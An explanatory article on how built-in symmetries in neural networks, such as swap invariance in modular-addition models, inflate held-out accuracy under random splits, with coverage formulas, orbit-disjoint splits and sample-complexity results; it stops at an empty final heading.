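# Generalization from built-in symmetry and how it inflates held-out scores

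## What is a built-in symmetry, and how does it differ from a learned algorithm?

A built-in symmetry is a property of a machine-learning model's design that makes the model treat certain different inputs as equivalent, whatever it learns in training. For example, an image classifier may respond the same way to a cat on the left of a photograph as to the same cat on the right. A program that predicts the properties of molecules may give the same result however its user numbers the atoms. Built-in symmetries are useful, and much of modern deep learning relies on them, but they make test scores harder to interpret. A model with a built-in symmetry can correctly answer a question that was not in its training data because its design treats that question as equivalent to one that was. Its answer looks the same as one from a model that has learned the rule behind the task.

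### Training sets, held-out sets and random splits

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the correct answers on a collection of examples, the training set. Matching those examples proves little, since a large enough network can store the answers one by one, as a lookup table would. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training, called the held-out set or test set, and count how many the trained network gets right. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021), a long survey of networks designed around symmetry, defines performance by how well a model does on new samples from the source that supplied the training data. Researchers usually get such samples by splitting all the examples at random into a training set and a test set.

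The argument for a random split is that a lookup table has no entry for a held-out item, so a model that only memorises should do no better there than guessing, and high accuracy must come from something more general. The argument is explicit in work on small arithmetic tasks. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on half of the table of an operation such as division modulo 97. (Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97, as a clock does with 12.) The networks received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no hint of their size or order. Held-out accuracy sometimes climbed from chance towards 100 per cent long after a network had memorised its half of the table. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, explain the same effect with addition modulo 67. They divide the pairs at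 random and use the test pairs only to check whether the model has found a general solution.

This argument depends on held-out items being new to the model. Shuffling keeps them out of the training set, but the architecture may still be unable to distinguish them from items that are in it.

### A model that cannot tell 5 + 9 from 9 + 5

A very small model is enough to show the problem:

f(a, b) = g(h(a) + h(b))

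Here a and b are two symbols. The function h turns each symbol into a list of numbers, the model adds the two lists, and g turns the total into an answer. Training can change h and g in any way, but h(a) + h(b) always equals h(b) + h(a), so f(a, b) equals f(b, a) for every setting of the weights, including the random setting before training starts. Suppose each list has just one number, h(5) is 0.3, h(9) is 1.1, and g has learned to output 14 when it receives 1.4. The model then answers both 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 correctly, even if 9 + 5 was never in the training set.

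*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) bases its theory of grokking on this model. The network of Pearce and colleagues has the same form, and one of the two architectures that *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) trains on modular addition also sums the two inputs first. The form is not limited to pairs. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) proved that a function of a set whose elements come from a countable collection ignores their order if and only if it can be computed by applying some function h to each element, summing the results, and applying another function g to the sum.

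Two transformations matter in this example: swapping the inputs and leaving them alone. Together they form a *group*, a set of transformations that contains the inverse of each member and the result of applying any two members in succession. The group's size, written |G|, is 2. The *orbit* of an input is everything the transformations can turn it into, so the orbit of (5, 9) consists of (5, 9) and (9, 5), while the orbit of (4, 4) contains only itself. Addition modulo 97 has 9,409 ordered pairs of inputs but only 4,753 orbits. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) describes each orbit as collapsing to a single effective example for a model with the right symmetry.

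A function is *invariant* if its output stays the same for every member of an orbit: f(t·x) = f(x) for every transformation t. It is *equivariant* if its output transforms along with its input: f(t·x) = t·f(x). The small model uses both. Its first step, which turns (a, b) into (h(a), h(b)), is equivariant because swapping the inputs swaps the two lists. The sum then discards the order, which makes the whole model invariant. Bronstein and colleagues describe equivariant layers followed by an invariant one as the general blueprint for most deep-learning architectures.

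### Convolution, pooling, graphs and attention

Convolutional layers, the standard component of image networks, apply one small filter with the same weights at every location in a picture. This makes the layer equivariant to shifts, meaning that if the picture moves ten pixels to the right, the layer's output does too, apart from effects at the border.

Pooling replaces the values at many positions with their sum, average or maximum, none of which depends on the order of the positions. Pooling over the whole image after a stack of convolutions turns shift equivariance into shift invariance. Many image networks instead flatten the values into one long list for an ordinary classifier, and Bronstein and colleagues point out that this loses the invariance.

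Message passing is the corresponding operation for graphs, which are sets of nodes with links between them, such as atoms and their bonds. Each node takes the sum, average or maximum of its neighbours' values and uses it to update its own value by a rule that all nodes share. The calculation doesn't use the nodes' numbering, so renumbering the nodes only reorders the outputs to match.

Attention is the core operation of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. It updates each token (a word or a piece of one) with a weighted average over all the tokens, and it computes the weights from the tokens' contents. If the tokens carry no information about position, shuffling them therefore shuffles the outputs in the same way. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives a short proof that follows the reordering through each matrix product.

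Working language models do not keep this last symmetry, because word order matters. Designers usually add position information to the tokens. Absolute positions leave no symmetry, according to *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (2025), whereas relative positions leave the symmetry of shifting the whole sequence. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) notes that a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, also carries position information. This is why a causal transformer can handle ordered text without position encodings, which is the starting point of *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025). A model's symmetries therefore depend on its complete architecture, not just on its use of attention.

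### Built-in and learned symmetry

A network can also become symmetric through training. The common method is augmentation, training on transformed copies of the data, such as rotated images with unchanged labels. A *built-in symmetry* holds for every input and every setting of the weights, whereas a *learned symmetry* holds, usually approximately, for the weights that training found. One model can have both kinds. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a small transformer without position encodings on three-dimensional point clouds. The design made the transformer insensitive to the order of the points, but the model had to learn from augmented data that rotating, moving or rescaling an object does not change what the object is.

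Accuracy alone may not reveal whether a network's invariance is built in or learned. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a five-layer network on handwritten digits in four orientations, leaving out the 9 because upside down it resembles a 6. Both versions saw rotated copies, but one also had rotation invariance built in, through shared weights in its first layer and pooling over the rotations. The built-in version reached 94.6 per cent accuracy and the unconstrained one 94.0. They then measured how much the raw output scores changed when an image was rotated. This error was zero for the built-in version and 98.6 for the other. In the unconstrained network, the image regions that drove the decision also failed to line up across orientations, and it seems to have learned a separate set of features for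 each orientation. When they gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing, the learned invariance broke down quickly, while the built-in invariance held.

Learned symmetry is not always this fragile. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a transformer on small rotations, movements and changes of scale, tested it on larger ones from a separate range, and found that its invariance extended beyond what it had seen. However, they tested larger transformations of familiar kinds of object, whereas Moskalev and colleagues tested familiar transformations of unfamiliar images, with a different architecture. Theoretical results also depend on the setting. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) studies why ordinary networks fail to extend a symmetry that appears in full for some classes in the data and only in part for others, but it also cites proofs that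 perfect augmentation makes ensembles of networks equivariant even away from the training data. The reach of a learned symmetry therefore needs to be measured case by case.

In arithmetic, a learned symmetry can be a sign of progress. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, tracked how far networks violated rules such as x + y = y + x during training. The networks first memorised their examples, then the violations shrank and held-out accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Over 20 runs per task, a threshold in the size of the violation separated the runs that solved the task from those that did not, though the boundary was not perfectly sharp. The same check for swapped inputs cannot measure learning in a network of the form g(h(a) + h(b)), which passes it even with random weights.

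### What counts as the intended algorithm

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the training set contains 6 + 8 = 14 and the test set contains 5 + 9. The two pairs lie in different orbits, so the model's design does not connect them. The model will give both pairs the same answer if h(5) + h(9) equals h(6) + h(8), which only training can bring about. One way is to space the symbols evenly along a line, so that h(k) = u + kv for fixed u and v. Then h(a) + h(b) = 2u + (a + b)v, which depends only on the total a + b, so g needs to learn just one answer for each total. In their experiments with the numbers 0 to 9, this structure emerged reliably only when the training set held more than about 40 per cent of the pairs.

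A network with evenly spaced symbols is doing addition in a meaningful sense. *The intended algorithm* here means any internal computation that would also give correct answers on inputs outside the orbits of the training data. It need not be the method people use. For addition modulo 67, Pearce and colleagues found a network that had in effect placed the numbers around circles and combined their angles, which is a valid way to add on a clock face.

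Swap symmetry alone does not lead a network to such a computation. The simplest version of the model that Pearce and colleagues tried had the symmetry built in, but it failed to generalize even with a penalty on large weights. It generalized only after they split at least one of its weight matrices into a product of two matrices.

Some symmetries prevent a learner from generalizing. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) considers a made-up language in which a two-letter word is valid if its letters are the same. The training words use only the letters A to X. The paper proves that if the training procedure treats Y and Z alike as second letters, and the data contain neither, then YY and YZ must on average receive the same score, so the learner has missed the rule. Networks with one, two and three hidden layers, trained on the 24 valid words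 from AA to XX and 48 invalid ones, behaved as the proof predicts. This symmetry is a property of the training procedure and need not hold in any single trained network, so inspecting a trained network would not reveal it.

### When a score is inflated

Correct held-out answers can have two origins. In *symmetry-driven generalization*, they follow from the architecture's symmetry plus stored training answers. In *mechanism-driven generalization*, they come from an internal computation that carries out the intended algorithm. The extreme case of symmetry-driven generalization is a *symmetric memoriser*, a model that stores its training answers, repeats each one for every member of that training item's orbit, and otherwise guesses. If a random split treats 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 as separate items, many held-out pairs will have their mirror image in the training set, and a symmetric memoriser will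 beat chance by a margin that depends on how many do.

The score of a model with a built-in symmetry is a true count of its correct answers. Someone who needs a system to handle pairs in either order can rely on that score, since order doesn't affect a sum and the designer was right to build that in. The score becomes *inflated* when someone offers it as evidence for a claim that the answers don't support, such as the claim that the model has learned to add. Because inflation is always relative to a claim, researchers can agree on every count of correct answers and still dispute whether a given score is inflated.

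Splitting the data carefully can remove the problem when the symmetry is known. Liu and colleagues count i + j and j + i as one sample, which leaves p(p + 1)/2 samples for p numbers, and only then divide the data. This is an *orbit-disjoint split*, which puts every orbit wholly in training or wholly in test. A model then can't raise its test score by memorizing 5 + 9 in training and using symmetry to answer 9 + 5. To do better than guessing, it must have learned some relation between different orbits.

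## How high can a model that only memorises score if a symmetry is built in?

A symmetric memoriser's score on a random split depends on the fraction of inputs used for training, the size of the orbits and the chance of guessing correctly, so researchers can calculate it from these quantities before training a model.

### Addition with a random split

Take addition modulo p, for an odd p, and let the training set be a random fraction q of the p² ordered pairs. For a held-out pair (a, b), the memoriser knows the answer if the training set contains the mirror pair (b, a), which has probability q. If not, it guesses, and is right one time in p. The p diagonal pairs, such as (4, 4), are an exception because they have no separate mirror that could be in the training set. Diagonal pairs make up 1/p of the table, so the *orbit coverage*, the share of held-out items with at least one member of their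 orbit in training, is on average

C = q(1 − 1/p)

The memoriser answers this share correctly and guesses the rest, so its expected held-out accuracy is

C + (1 − C)/p

For p = 113 and q = 0.3, coverage is 0.3 × 112/113, or 29.7 per cent. Lucky guesses add 0.6 percentage points, for a total of 30.4 per cent. A lookup table with no symmetry would score 1/113, or 0.9 per cent. For p = 97 and q = 0.5, coverage is 49.5 per cent and the total is 50.0 per cent. The approximation "q plus chance" gives 30.9 and 51.0 per cent. These are slightly too high because diagonal pairs have no mirror and because the memoriser guesses only when it has no stored answer.

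For a network with the symmetry built in, coverage C is also the minimum held-out accuracy once the network fits its whole training set, whatever else it has learned. The network gets a held-out mirror pair right exactly when it gets the twin in the training set right, so held-out accuracy rises with training accuracy from the first step.

### Larger groups of transformations

Two inputs have only one other order, but many symmetries offer more ways to meet a familiar item. In an orbit of full size, a held-out item has |G| − 1 relatives. Each of them misses the training set with probability 1 − q, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^(|G| − 1), and the coverage is

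1 − (1 − q)^(|G| − 1)

With |G| = 2 this gives q, the same as the earlier result with the diagonal excluded. A square board has four rotations (including the one that leaves it unchanged) and four reflections, so each held-out position has seven relatives. Training on a tenth of all positions covers 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent, of the rest, and training on three tenths covers 1 − 0.7⁷, or 92 per cent.

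| Symmetry | \|G\| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping two inputs | 2 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Turning a square board | 4 | 27% | 66% | 88% |
| Reordering three inputs | 6 | 41% | 83% | 97% |
| Turning and reflecting a square board | 8 | 52% | 92% | 99% |

These figures include only coverage, and correct guesses on the uncovered positions raise the score further. If the question about each board has a yes-or-no answer, a symmetric memoriser trained on a tenth of the positions is right about 76 per cent of the time.

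For an input with an orbit of size s, the exponent in the formula is s − 1. A board that looks the same after a half turn has a smaller orbit and so fewer relatives, and an empty board has none. A more important limit is that q is a share of all possible inputs, not of the data collected. A complete addition table contains every mirror pair, but a collection of photographs almost never contains an exact shifted copy of one of its own pictures, so its coverage in this strict sense is close to zero even for a perfectly shift-invariant network. The calculation is most useful for tasks whose inputs researchers can list in full, such as small arithmetic tables and board positions.

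### Lieberum, Shah and the score near one half

A score of this kind appeared in a discussion of grokking on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, argued that training favours circuits that handle many examples at once over circuits that each store one. Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments, and Tom Lieberum ran a quick experiment on the side question of whether a higher learning rate would speed up grokking. Lieberum used a personal re-implementation of the set-up and trained on modular addition.

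Training accuracy reached 100 per cent after 500 steps, but validation accuracy had been rising at the same time. Lieberum was the first to suspect the split, which might have put x + y in training and y + x in validation. Shah then pointed out that validation accuracy was almost 50 per cent when training accuracy reached 100 per cent, about what a model would score if it "understood commutativity but nothing else about the function". Shah concluded that the real grokking probably came later, at around step 1,500.

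Shah's reading is plausible, but it works only if Lieberum trained on about half of the pairs, and the thread doesn't give the fraction. With 30 per cent, commutativity alone would have produced a score near 0.3, and the rest would need another explanation. The thread also leaves open whether the network was symmetric by design or had learned to be. At Shah's suggestion Lieberum went on to try a non-commutative task, multiplying permutations of five objects, and then modular division. That would have been a good test, since a plateau caused by commutativity should vanish. But the two of them were interested in learning rates, and neither reported whether it did. (Lieberum later co-wrote *Progress measures for grokking* (2023), which worked out the circuits that fully trained networks use for this task.)

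### Networks with an exact swap symmetry

Pearce and colleagues use one input matrix for both numbers, so the swap symmetry of their network is exact. They split the data at random but don't give the training fraction. They describe test accuracy during the memorising phase as "essentially random", which is 1.5 per cent for addition modulo 67.

That description is hard to reconcile with the floor. If the random division was over ordered pairs and the training set was a sizeable part of the table, a network that had memorised it should already have scored about q. Perhaps Pearce and colleagues counted a + b and b + a as one pair. Or the description may be loose, since it comes from a passage about a second task, which asks whether the first three digits of a sequence contain an odd number of 1s. For any network of this type, if the test curve stays flat at chance after the network has fitted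 its training set, mirror pairs were probably kept together. A flat stretch near q suggests that they were split.

*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) raises the same question, because its test network adds the two embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the symbols) to enforce commutativity. Its data set is the full table of 12,769 ordered pairs for p = 113. If the split doesn't keep the mirror pairs (a, b) and (b, a) together, every run that fits the training set also gets the test pairs whose mirrors are in that set right. Early test accuracy would then be a poor measure of how much the network had generalized. The comparison the experiment was built for, between levels of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), would still be valid because all runs share one split.

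Some practitioners have spotted the problem independently. In *The grokking challenge?*, a discussion on a forum run by the company Numenta, a contributor encoded pairs of numbers for addition modulo 97 by adding the two numbers' codes. The contributor noticed that this gives (i, j) and (j, i) the same code, and used only half of the pairs to avoid training on one and testing on the other.

A precaution against memorising can also miss mirror pairs. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) uses what it calls a disjoint-pair split "to prevent pair-level memorization". The split shuffles all 9,409 ordered pairs for p = 97 and puts 4,704 in training and 4,705 in the test. No ordered pair appears on both sides, but by the formula about 2,330 of the test pairs have their mirror in training. A model could therefore reach about 50 per cent by learning that order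 doesn't matter and memorising the training pairs. This does not mean that half of any reported score comes from symmetry, because the models read the sums as text, in which 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 are different strings, and nothing in such a model forces it to give them the same answer.

### Why position embeddings remove the floor

Transformers usually have no guaranteed floor, because they use position embeddings. A position embedding is a list of numbers that the model adds to a token's own list to mark its place. The symbol 5, whose own list is h(5), enters as h(5) + u if it comes first and as h(5) + v if it comes second. Attention computes its weights from each token's content and position together, so swapping 5 and 9 generally changes the result. If the model only added up its inputs, the swap would make no difference, since both orders give h(5) + h(9) + u + v. The causal mask of the network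 in *Grokking* also made it sensitive to order.

Training can still make such a network symmetric by making the difference between u and v irrelevant. *Grokking* suggests that this is easy for a transformer. But the network then has to learn the symmetry, and it may do so early in training, late, or only partly.

In one public example, the symmetry came late. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* documents a one-layer transformer trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113, the same numbers as in the first worked example, where a symmetric memoriser scores 30.4 per cent. The transformer's training accuracy passed 99 per cent at epoch 136 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but its held-out accuracy stayed near chance for thousands of epochs, so it was memorising without the symmetry.

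*Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) tested for the symmetry itself by checking how often a network gives the same answer to a + b and b + a. Under standard training, the network did not obey the symmetry even on its training data until it grokked. When training also added perturbations, the network obeyed it as soon as it had fitted the training set. Directly penalising differences between the two answers sped up learning even more.

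The most detailed measurements fall in between. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained a one-block transformer on a random fifth of the pairs for p = 113 and scored held-out pairs separately by whether their mirror was in the training set. Between 2,023 and 2,083 of the 10,216 held-out pairs had a mirror there (19.8 to 20.4 per cent), which agrees with the formula's 19.8. When the network first fitted its whole training set, it was right on 28 per cent of these pairs (the median over runs) and on 0.06 per cent of the others. An exactly symmetric network would have been right on all of these pairs, so this network's symmetry was learned and still incomplete. Its overall held-out accuracy works out at roughly 6 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for a symmetric memoriser.

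The 0.06 per cent score is well below the 0.9 per cent expected from blind guessing. This is probably because, when given an unfamiliar pair, a memorising network reuses answers from training pairs that contain one of the same numbers. Those answers are always wrong for the new pair, because changing only one number in a sum changes the result.

With p = 61 and a training fraction of 0.33, the same kind of network came close to being a symmetric memoriser for a while. In eight of ten runs it had learned 90 per cent of the mirror pairs by update 520. Soon afterwards, when Kumar and Sankaranarayanan began to measure the main rise in accuracy, the score on all held-out pairs was between 0.27 and 0.34, compared with the formula's 0.336. Accuracy on the pairs without a mirror did not reach 10 per cent until about update 1,800. For more than a thousand updates, the overall curve would have shown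 the network getting about a third of held-out sums right, although nearly all of those were training sums with the two numbers swapped.

The mirror pairs also affected whether individual runs passed. One condition for passing was that at least 75 per cent of the rise in held-out accuracy fell within a window of training that could start only after the network had fitted its training set. At p = 61, the rise from the mirror pairs often came before the window opened, and five of the ten runs failed. All ten passed when judged only on pairs without a mirror.

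*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) measures learned symmetry by counting how often f(a, b) equals f(b, a) on test pairs. The paper warns that on a commutative task, any model with perfect test accuracy also scores perfectly on this measure, even if it is a lookup table. It therefore compares agreement on swapped pairs with agreement on all pairs that share an answer. If a network gives the same answer to 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 well before it does so for 5 + 9 and 6 + 8, it has probably learned something about order in particular.

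### Subtraction and non-commutative groups

Subtraction is a useful comparison because its table has the same size and the same number of possible answers, but order matters. A symmetric memoriser that has seen 9 − 5 = 4 will also answer 4 for 5 − 9, which is wrong. For p = 113 and q = 0.3, its accuracy is 30.4 per cent on addition but 0.6 per cent on subtraction, slightly worse than guessing. It also can't fit its whole training set. When the set contains both 9 − 5 and 5 − 9, it gets at most one right, which limits its training accuracy to about 85 per cent.

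An exactly symmetric network therefore can't learn subtraction, and comparing its scores on addition and subtraction only confirms that it is symmetric. The comparison is more informative for a network that could learn either task. Subtracting b is the same as adding −b, so if a network has entirely separate weights for its two inputs, subtraction is addition with the second input's symbols renamed. Because the symbols are arbitrary, the two tasks should be equally hard for such a network. If a transformer needs less data for addition, the difference must come from something it shares between the two positions, such as a single embedding for each symbol.

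*Grokking* reports that operations that ignore order, such as x + y and x² + y², tended to need less training data than similar operations that depend on it, such as x − y and x² + xy + y² + x. Power and colleagues thought that this might be partly due to the architecture. A random split gives the symmetric operations a further advantage, because the reverse of a held-out pair may be in the training set with the same answer. This advantage can't by itself explain how a network gets from the score that memorisation allows to 99 per cent.

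Subtraction still links mirror pairs, because the answer to b − a is the negative of the answer to a − b. A network that had learned which symbols are negatives of each other could use this. Hwang and Park replace commutativity with a substitute identity when they track symmetry in subtraction. A non-commutative group breaks the link more thoroughly. The permutations of five objects form a group called S₅, which has 120 members. Two members chosen at random give the same product in both orders only 7 times in 120, and a symmetric memoriser trained on half of the S₅ table would score about 3 per cent. But S₅ also differs from addition in other ways, such as having more symbols and a more complicated structure, so a lower score on S₅ can't be attributed to the missing symmetry alone.

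### What parallelograms add to mirror pairs

The other way to isolate the effect is to keep the symmetry in the network but remove it from the test. Liu and colleagues do this by counting i + j and j + i as one sample, so no held-out sum appears in training with its numbers swapped. One of their memorising networks, trained on sums of the numbers 0 to 10, had a validation accuracy of 0.1, about the same as always answering 10, the most common sum.

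To explain how such a network ever does better, Liu and colleagues look for parallelograms among the embeddings. Write E₅ for the embedding of 5. Four numbers i, j, m and n form a parallelogram if

Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ

up to a small error. The name comes from geometry: if two pairs of points have the same sum, they have the same midpoint, and so they are the two diagonals of a parallelogram. This is the relation that lets a network answer 5 + 9 after learning 6 + 8. A mirror pair is the trivial case, in which both sides contain the same two embeddings and the equation holds for any weights. All other parallelograms depend on where training has put the embeddings.

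One parallelogram can follow from others. Suppose that the training set contains 2 + 7 and 3 + 6, which both make 9, and 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, which both make 15. If training makes the embeddings of each pair add up to the same total, then

E₂ + E₇ = E₃ + E₆ and E₆ + E₉ = E₇ + E₈

If we add the two equations and cancel E₆ and E₇ from both sides, we get E₂ + E₉ = E₃ + E₈, so a network that has memorised 2 + 9 = 11 will also get 3 + 8 right, although no training example links these two sums. Relations like this eventually force the embeddings into an evenly spaced line.

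The first step may not happen. Liu and colleagues prove that sums with the same answer have the same total if the network fits its training data perfectly and its later layers never map two different totals to one answer. Real networks can break the second condition, and networks that memorise do, for example by storing the answer 9 separately for two unrelated totals. So whether parallelograms form depends on training, including factors such as how quickly the embeddings change compared with the later layers.

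Liu and colleagues use the parallelograms in a trained network to predict which sums it should get right, and the predicted accuracy closely follows the measured accuracy. Both figures include the training sums, which makes agreement somewhat easier, but the relation also appears in validation scores alone. The memorising network, with a validation accuracy of 0.1, had essentially none of the possible parallelograms, while a network that reached 0.9 had 60 per cent of them. The second network didn't need them all because each held-out sum needs only one partner in the training set.

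These relations can cover far more held-out pairs than the swap does, according to the coverage formula. For addition modulo p, a mirror pair gives each held-out item one relative. A complete set of parallelograms connects it to all p − 1 other ordered pairs with the same answer, as if the network were invariant to adding any number to one input and subtracting it from the other. With p = 113 and a training set of 5 per cent of the table, the swap covers about 5 per cent of the held-out pairs, while the full set of relations covers 1 − 0.95¹¹², or 99.7 per cent. The memoriser's formula applies in both cases, but only the swap is built into the architecture. The network has to learn the other relations, and learning them all amounts to learning modular addition.

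### What happens when mirror pairs stay together

Orbit-disjoint splits can make a task look much harder. *Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks* (2019) trained classifiers on pictures of sums and always held out n + m together with m + n. With the 100 sums of the numbers 0 to 9, the networks got none of the held-out pairs right. With the 900 sums of the numbers 0 to 29, they had to train on 86 per cent of the pictures to get more than 90 per cent of the rest right.

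*Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) removed mirror pairs by keeping only sums i + j with i greater than j. For addition modulo 53, with half of the remaining data in training, test accuracy peaked at 0.85. Part of the shortfall comes from having fewer examples, since raising the modulus to 75, which restores the original number of examples, improved accuracy considerably but not to 100 per cent. With modulus 53, training on 80 per cent of the data was enough for the network to generalize. Keeping only sums with i greater than j also means that small numbers rarely appear in the network's first input and large numbers rarely appear in its second.

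The mirror-free split of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan avoids that side effect by keeping both orders of every pair and always putting them on the same side of the split. At p = 61, held-out accuracy at the start of the main rise was between 0.7 and 3.6 per cent with this split, around the chance level of 1.6, instead of about a third. Nine of the ten runs then generalized well enough to pass. They needed to train on 55 per cent of the table instead of 33, which gave about the same number of distinct sums, roughly 1,040. The one mirror-free run at 33 per cent, which had 622 distinct sums, did not generalize within 15,000 updates.

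Keeping orbits together also makes the training set itself symmetric, and some learners generalise badly from symmetric training sets. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) studied recursive feature machines, a method that learns features without a neural network. On certain splits that a reflection of the addition table leaves unchanged, they scored 0 per cent on the test. Moving one random example from training to test, which breaks the symmetry, raised the score to 98 per cent in some cases. The transformers of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did not have this problem, so the effect depends on the learner. A score of zero on a symmetric split may therefore be due to how the learner interacts with that split, and trying a second split that breaks the symmetry can test this.

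## How much data does a correct symmetry save, and what does a wrong one cost?

Networks with the right symmetry tend to need less training data on photographs, because a held-out picture can closely resemble a shifted version of a training picture. A symmetric memoriser would gain almost nothing there, because it needs an exact match. Theorists have calculated how large the reduction in training data can be, but their results assume conditions that many real datasets don't meet. In those datasets, symmetry can reduce accuracy.

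### Splitting the error in two

Averaging turns any model into a symmetric one. Run a model f on every member of an input's orbit, take the mean of the outputs, and call the resulting model f̄. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved that

error of f = error of f̄ + variation of f within orbits

Here the error is the mean squared difference from the correct answer, and the variation is the mean squared difference between f and f̄. Suppose a model predicts 13 for 5 + 9 and 16 for 9 + 5. Its squared errors are 1 and 4, with a mean of 2.5. The averaged model predicts 14.5 for both, so its error is 0.25. Each original prediction was 1.5 away from the average, so the variation is 2.25. The averaged model's error and the variation add up to the original model's error of 2.5.

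The split is exact because the cross term in the square vanishes: f̄ has the same error on every member of an orbit, and the deviations of f from f̄ sum to zero over that orbit. This requires the correct answer to be the same across the orbit and every member of the orbit to be equally likely as an input. Random noise in the answers doesn't break the split if it averages to zero and is independent of the input. The same split holds for equivariant targets if each output is transformed back before averaging.

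Variation can't be negative, so under these conditions averaging never increases any model's squared error. This is the theoretical argument for *test-time averaging*, which runs a trained model on several transformed copies of a test item and averages the outputs. The guarantee doesn't cover voting, which some puzzle solvers use instead. If a classifier is right in one orientation out of four and gives the same wrong answer in the other three, a majority vote lowers its accuracy from 25 per cent to zero.

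For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi calculated the average benefit exactly. With d random inputs and n training examples, where n is greater than d + 1, averaging reduces the squared error by

σ² × dim A / (n − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and dim A is the number of independent directions in the model's weights that the symmetry rules out. Take 20 inputs and 41 examples, for which ordinary regression has an error of 1.00σ² beyond the unavoidable noise. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, a linear model can use only their sum. The symmetry then rules out 19 of the 20 directions, and averaging removes 0.95σ². If the symmetry only flips the sign of one input, it rules out one direction and averaging removes 0.05σ².

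The number of transformations does not appear in this formula. Shifting the 20 inputs around a circle gives only 20 transformations, while reordering them freely gives 2.4 billion billion, but both leave a linear model with only the sum of the inputs to use. The two symmetries therefore help it equally.

### Where the factor |G| comes from

The claim that a symmetry multiplies the value of data by |G| comes mainly from work on kernel regression, which predicts an answer from a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs. A fixed formula, the kernel, computes each similarity. Theorists use kernel regression as a stand-in for very wide neural networks because these networks behave like kernel methods under some conditions. An invariant kernel measures the similarity between orbits, so it treats all members of an orbit as one input.

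Consider a function on a disc that stays the same under quarter turns. Its values on one quarter determine the rest. Rotating 100 training points into that quarter covers it as densely as 400 points would cover the whole disc. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved a general version in which the error is proportional to

(σ² × V / n)^(s / (s + d/2))

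V is the volume of the input space after such folding, d is its dimension, and s measures the smoothness of the target. A finite group divides V by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying n by |G|. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no other method can beat this rate in the worst case. If s equals d, the exponent is 2/3, so four times as much effective data reduces the error by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 4. Continuous symmetries, such as all rotations of a sphere, can save more because folding also reduces the dimension.

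The theorem assumes a smooth, exactly invariant target, independent training examples, and inputs from a bounded space without edges, such as the surface of a sphere. Tahmasebi and Jegelka sample the inputs uniformly for simplicity but state that the results also hold for non-uniform sampling. The saving approaches a factor of |G| as the amount of data grows. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, found that an invariant kernel always saves some data, but the saving at a given sample size can be well below |G|.

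For inputs made of very many numbers, the saving may not follow |G|. *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) studies signals of d pixels whose labels don't change when the signal shifts around a circle. There are d such shifts, and the saving is a factor of about d. The paper also studies smooth signals built from d wave components, which can shift by any amount. This group is infinite, but the saving is still only about d, so counting transformed copies gives the wrong prediction, as it does in linear regression.

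Mei and colleagues checked the size of the saving in simulations with 30 pixels. A standard kernel needed on the order of 30 examples to learn a linear target, 30² for a quadratic one and 30³ for a cubic one. The invariant kernel needed a small constant number for the linear target, on the order of 30 for the quadratic and 30² for the cubic.

They also found that averaging a standard kernel method's outputs at test time hardly improved it. In their setting, the method learns the simpler part of the target accurately and predicts almost nothing of the more complex part. Its outputs are already nearly consistent within orbits, so by Elesedy and Zaidi's formula averaging has little error to remove, and it can't supply the missing complex part. Training the same method on every transformed copy of the data, by contrast, gives exactly the predictions of the invariant kernel.

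Similarly, a built-in symmetry can keep a model's error from rising in unfamiliar orientations without making that error low. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained models to predict the next state of a physical system from examples in a narrow range of orientations. The equivariant model's error was the same in every orientation, which the symmetry guarantees whatever the weights. An unconstrained network's error was about 13 times as high in the worst unseen orientation as in the familiar ones in two dimensions, and 17 times as high in three. But the equivariant model's error in three dimensions was still 43 per cent of the error from predicting no change at all, and it had no advantage over the unconstrained network in the familiar orientations. Testing it in new orientations therefore confirmed the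 symmetry but gave no further information about how well it had learned the physics.

### The petal experiment

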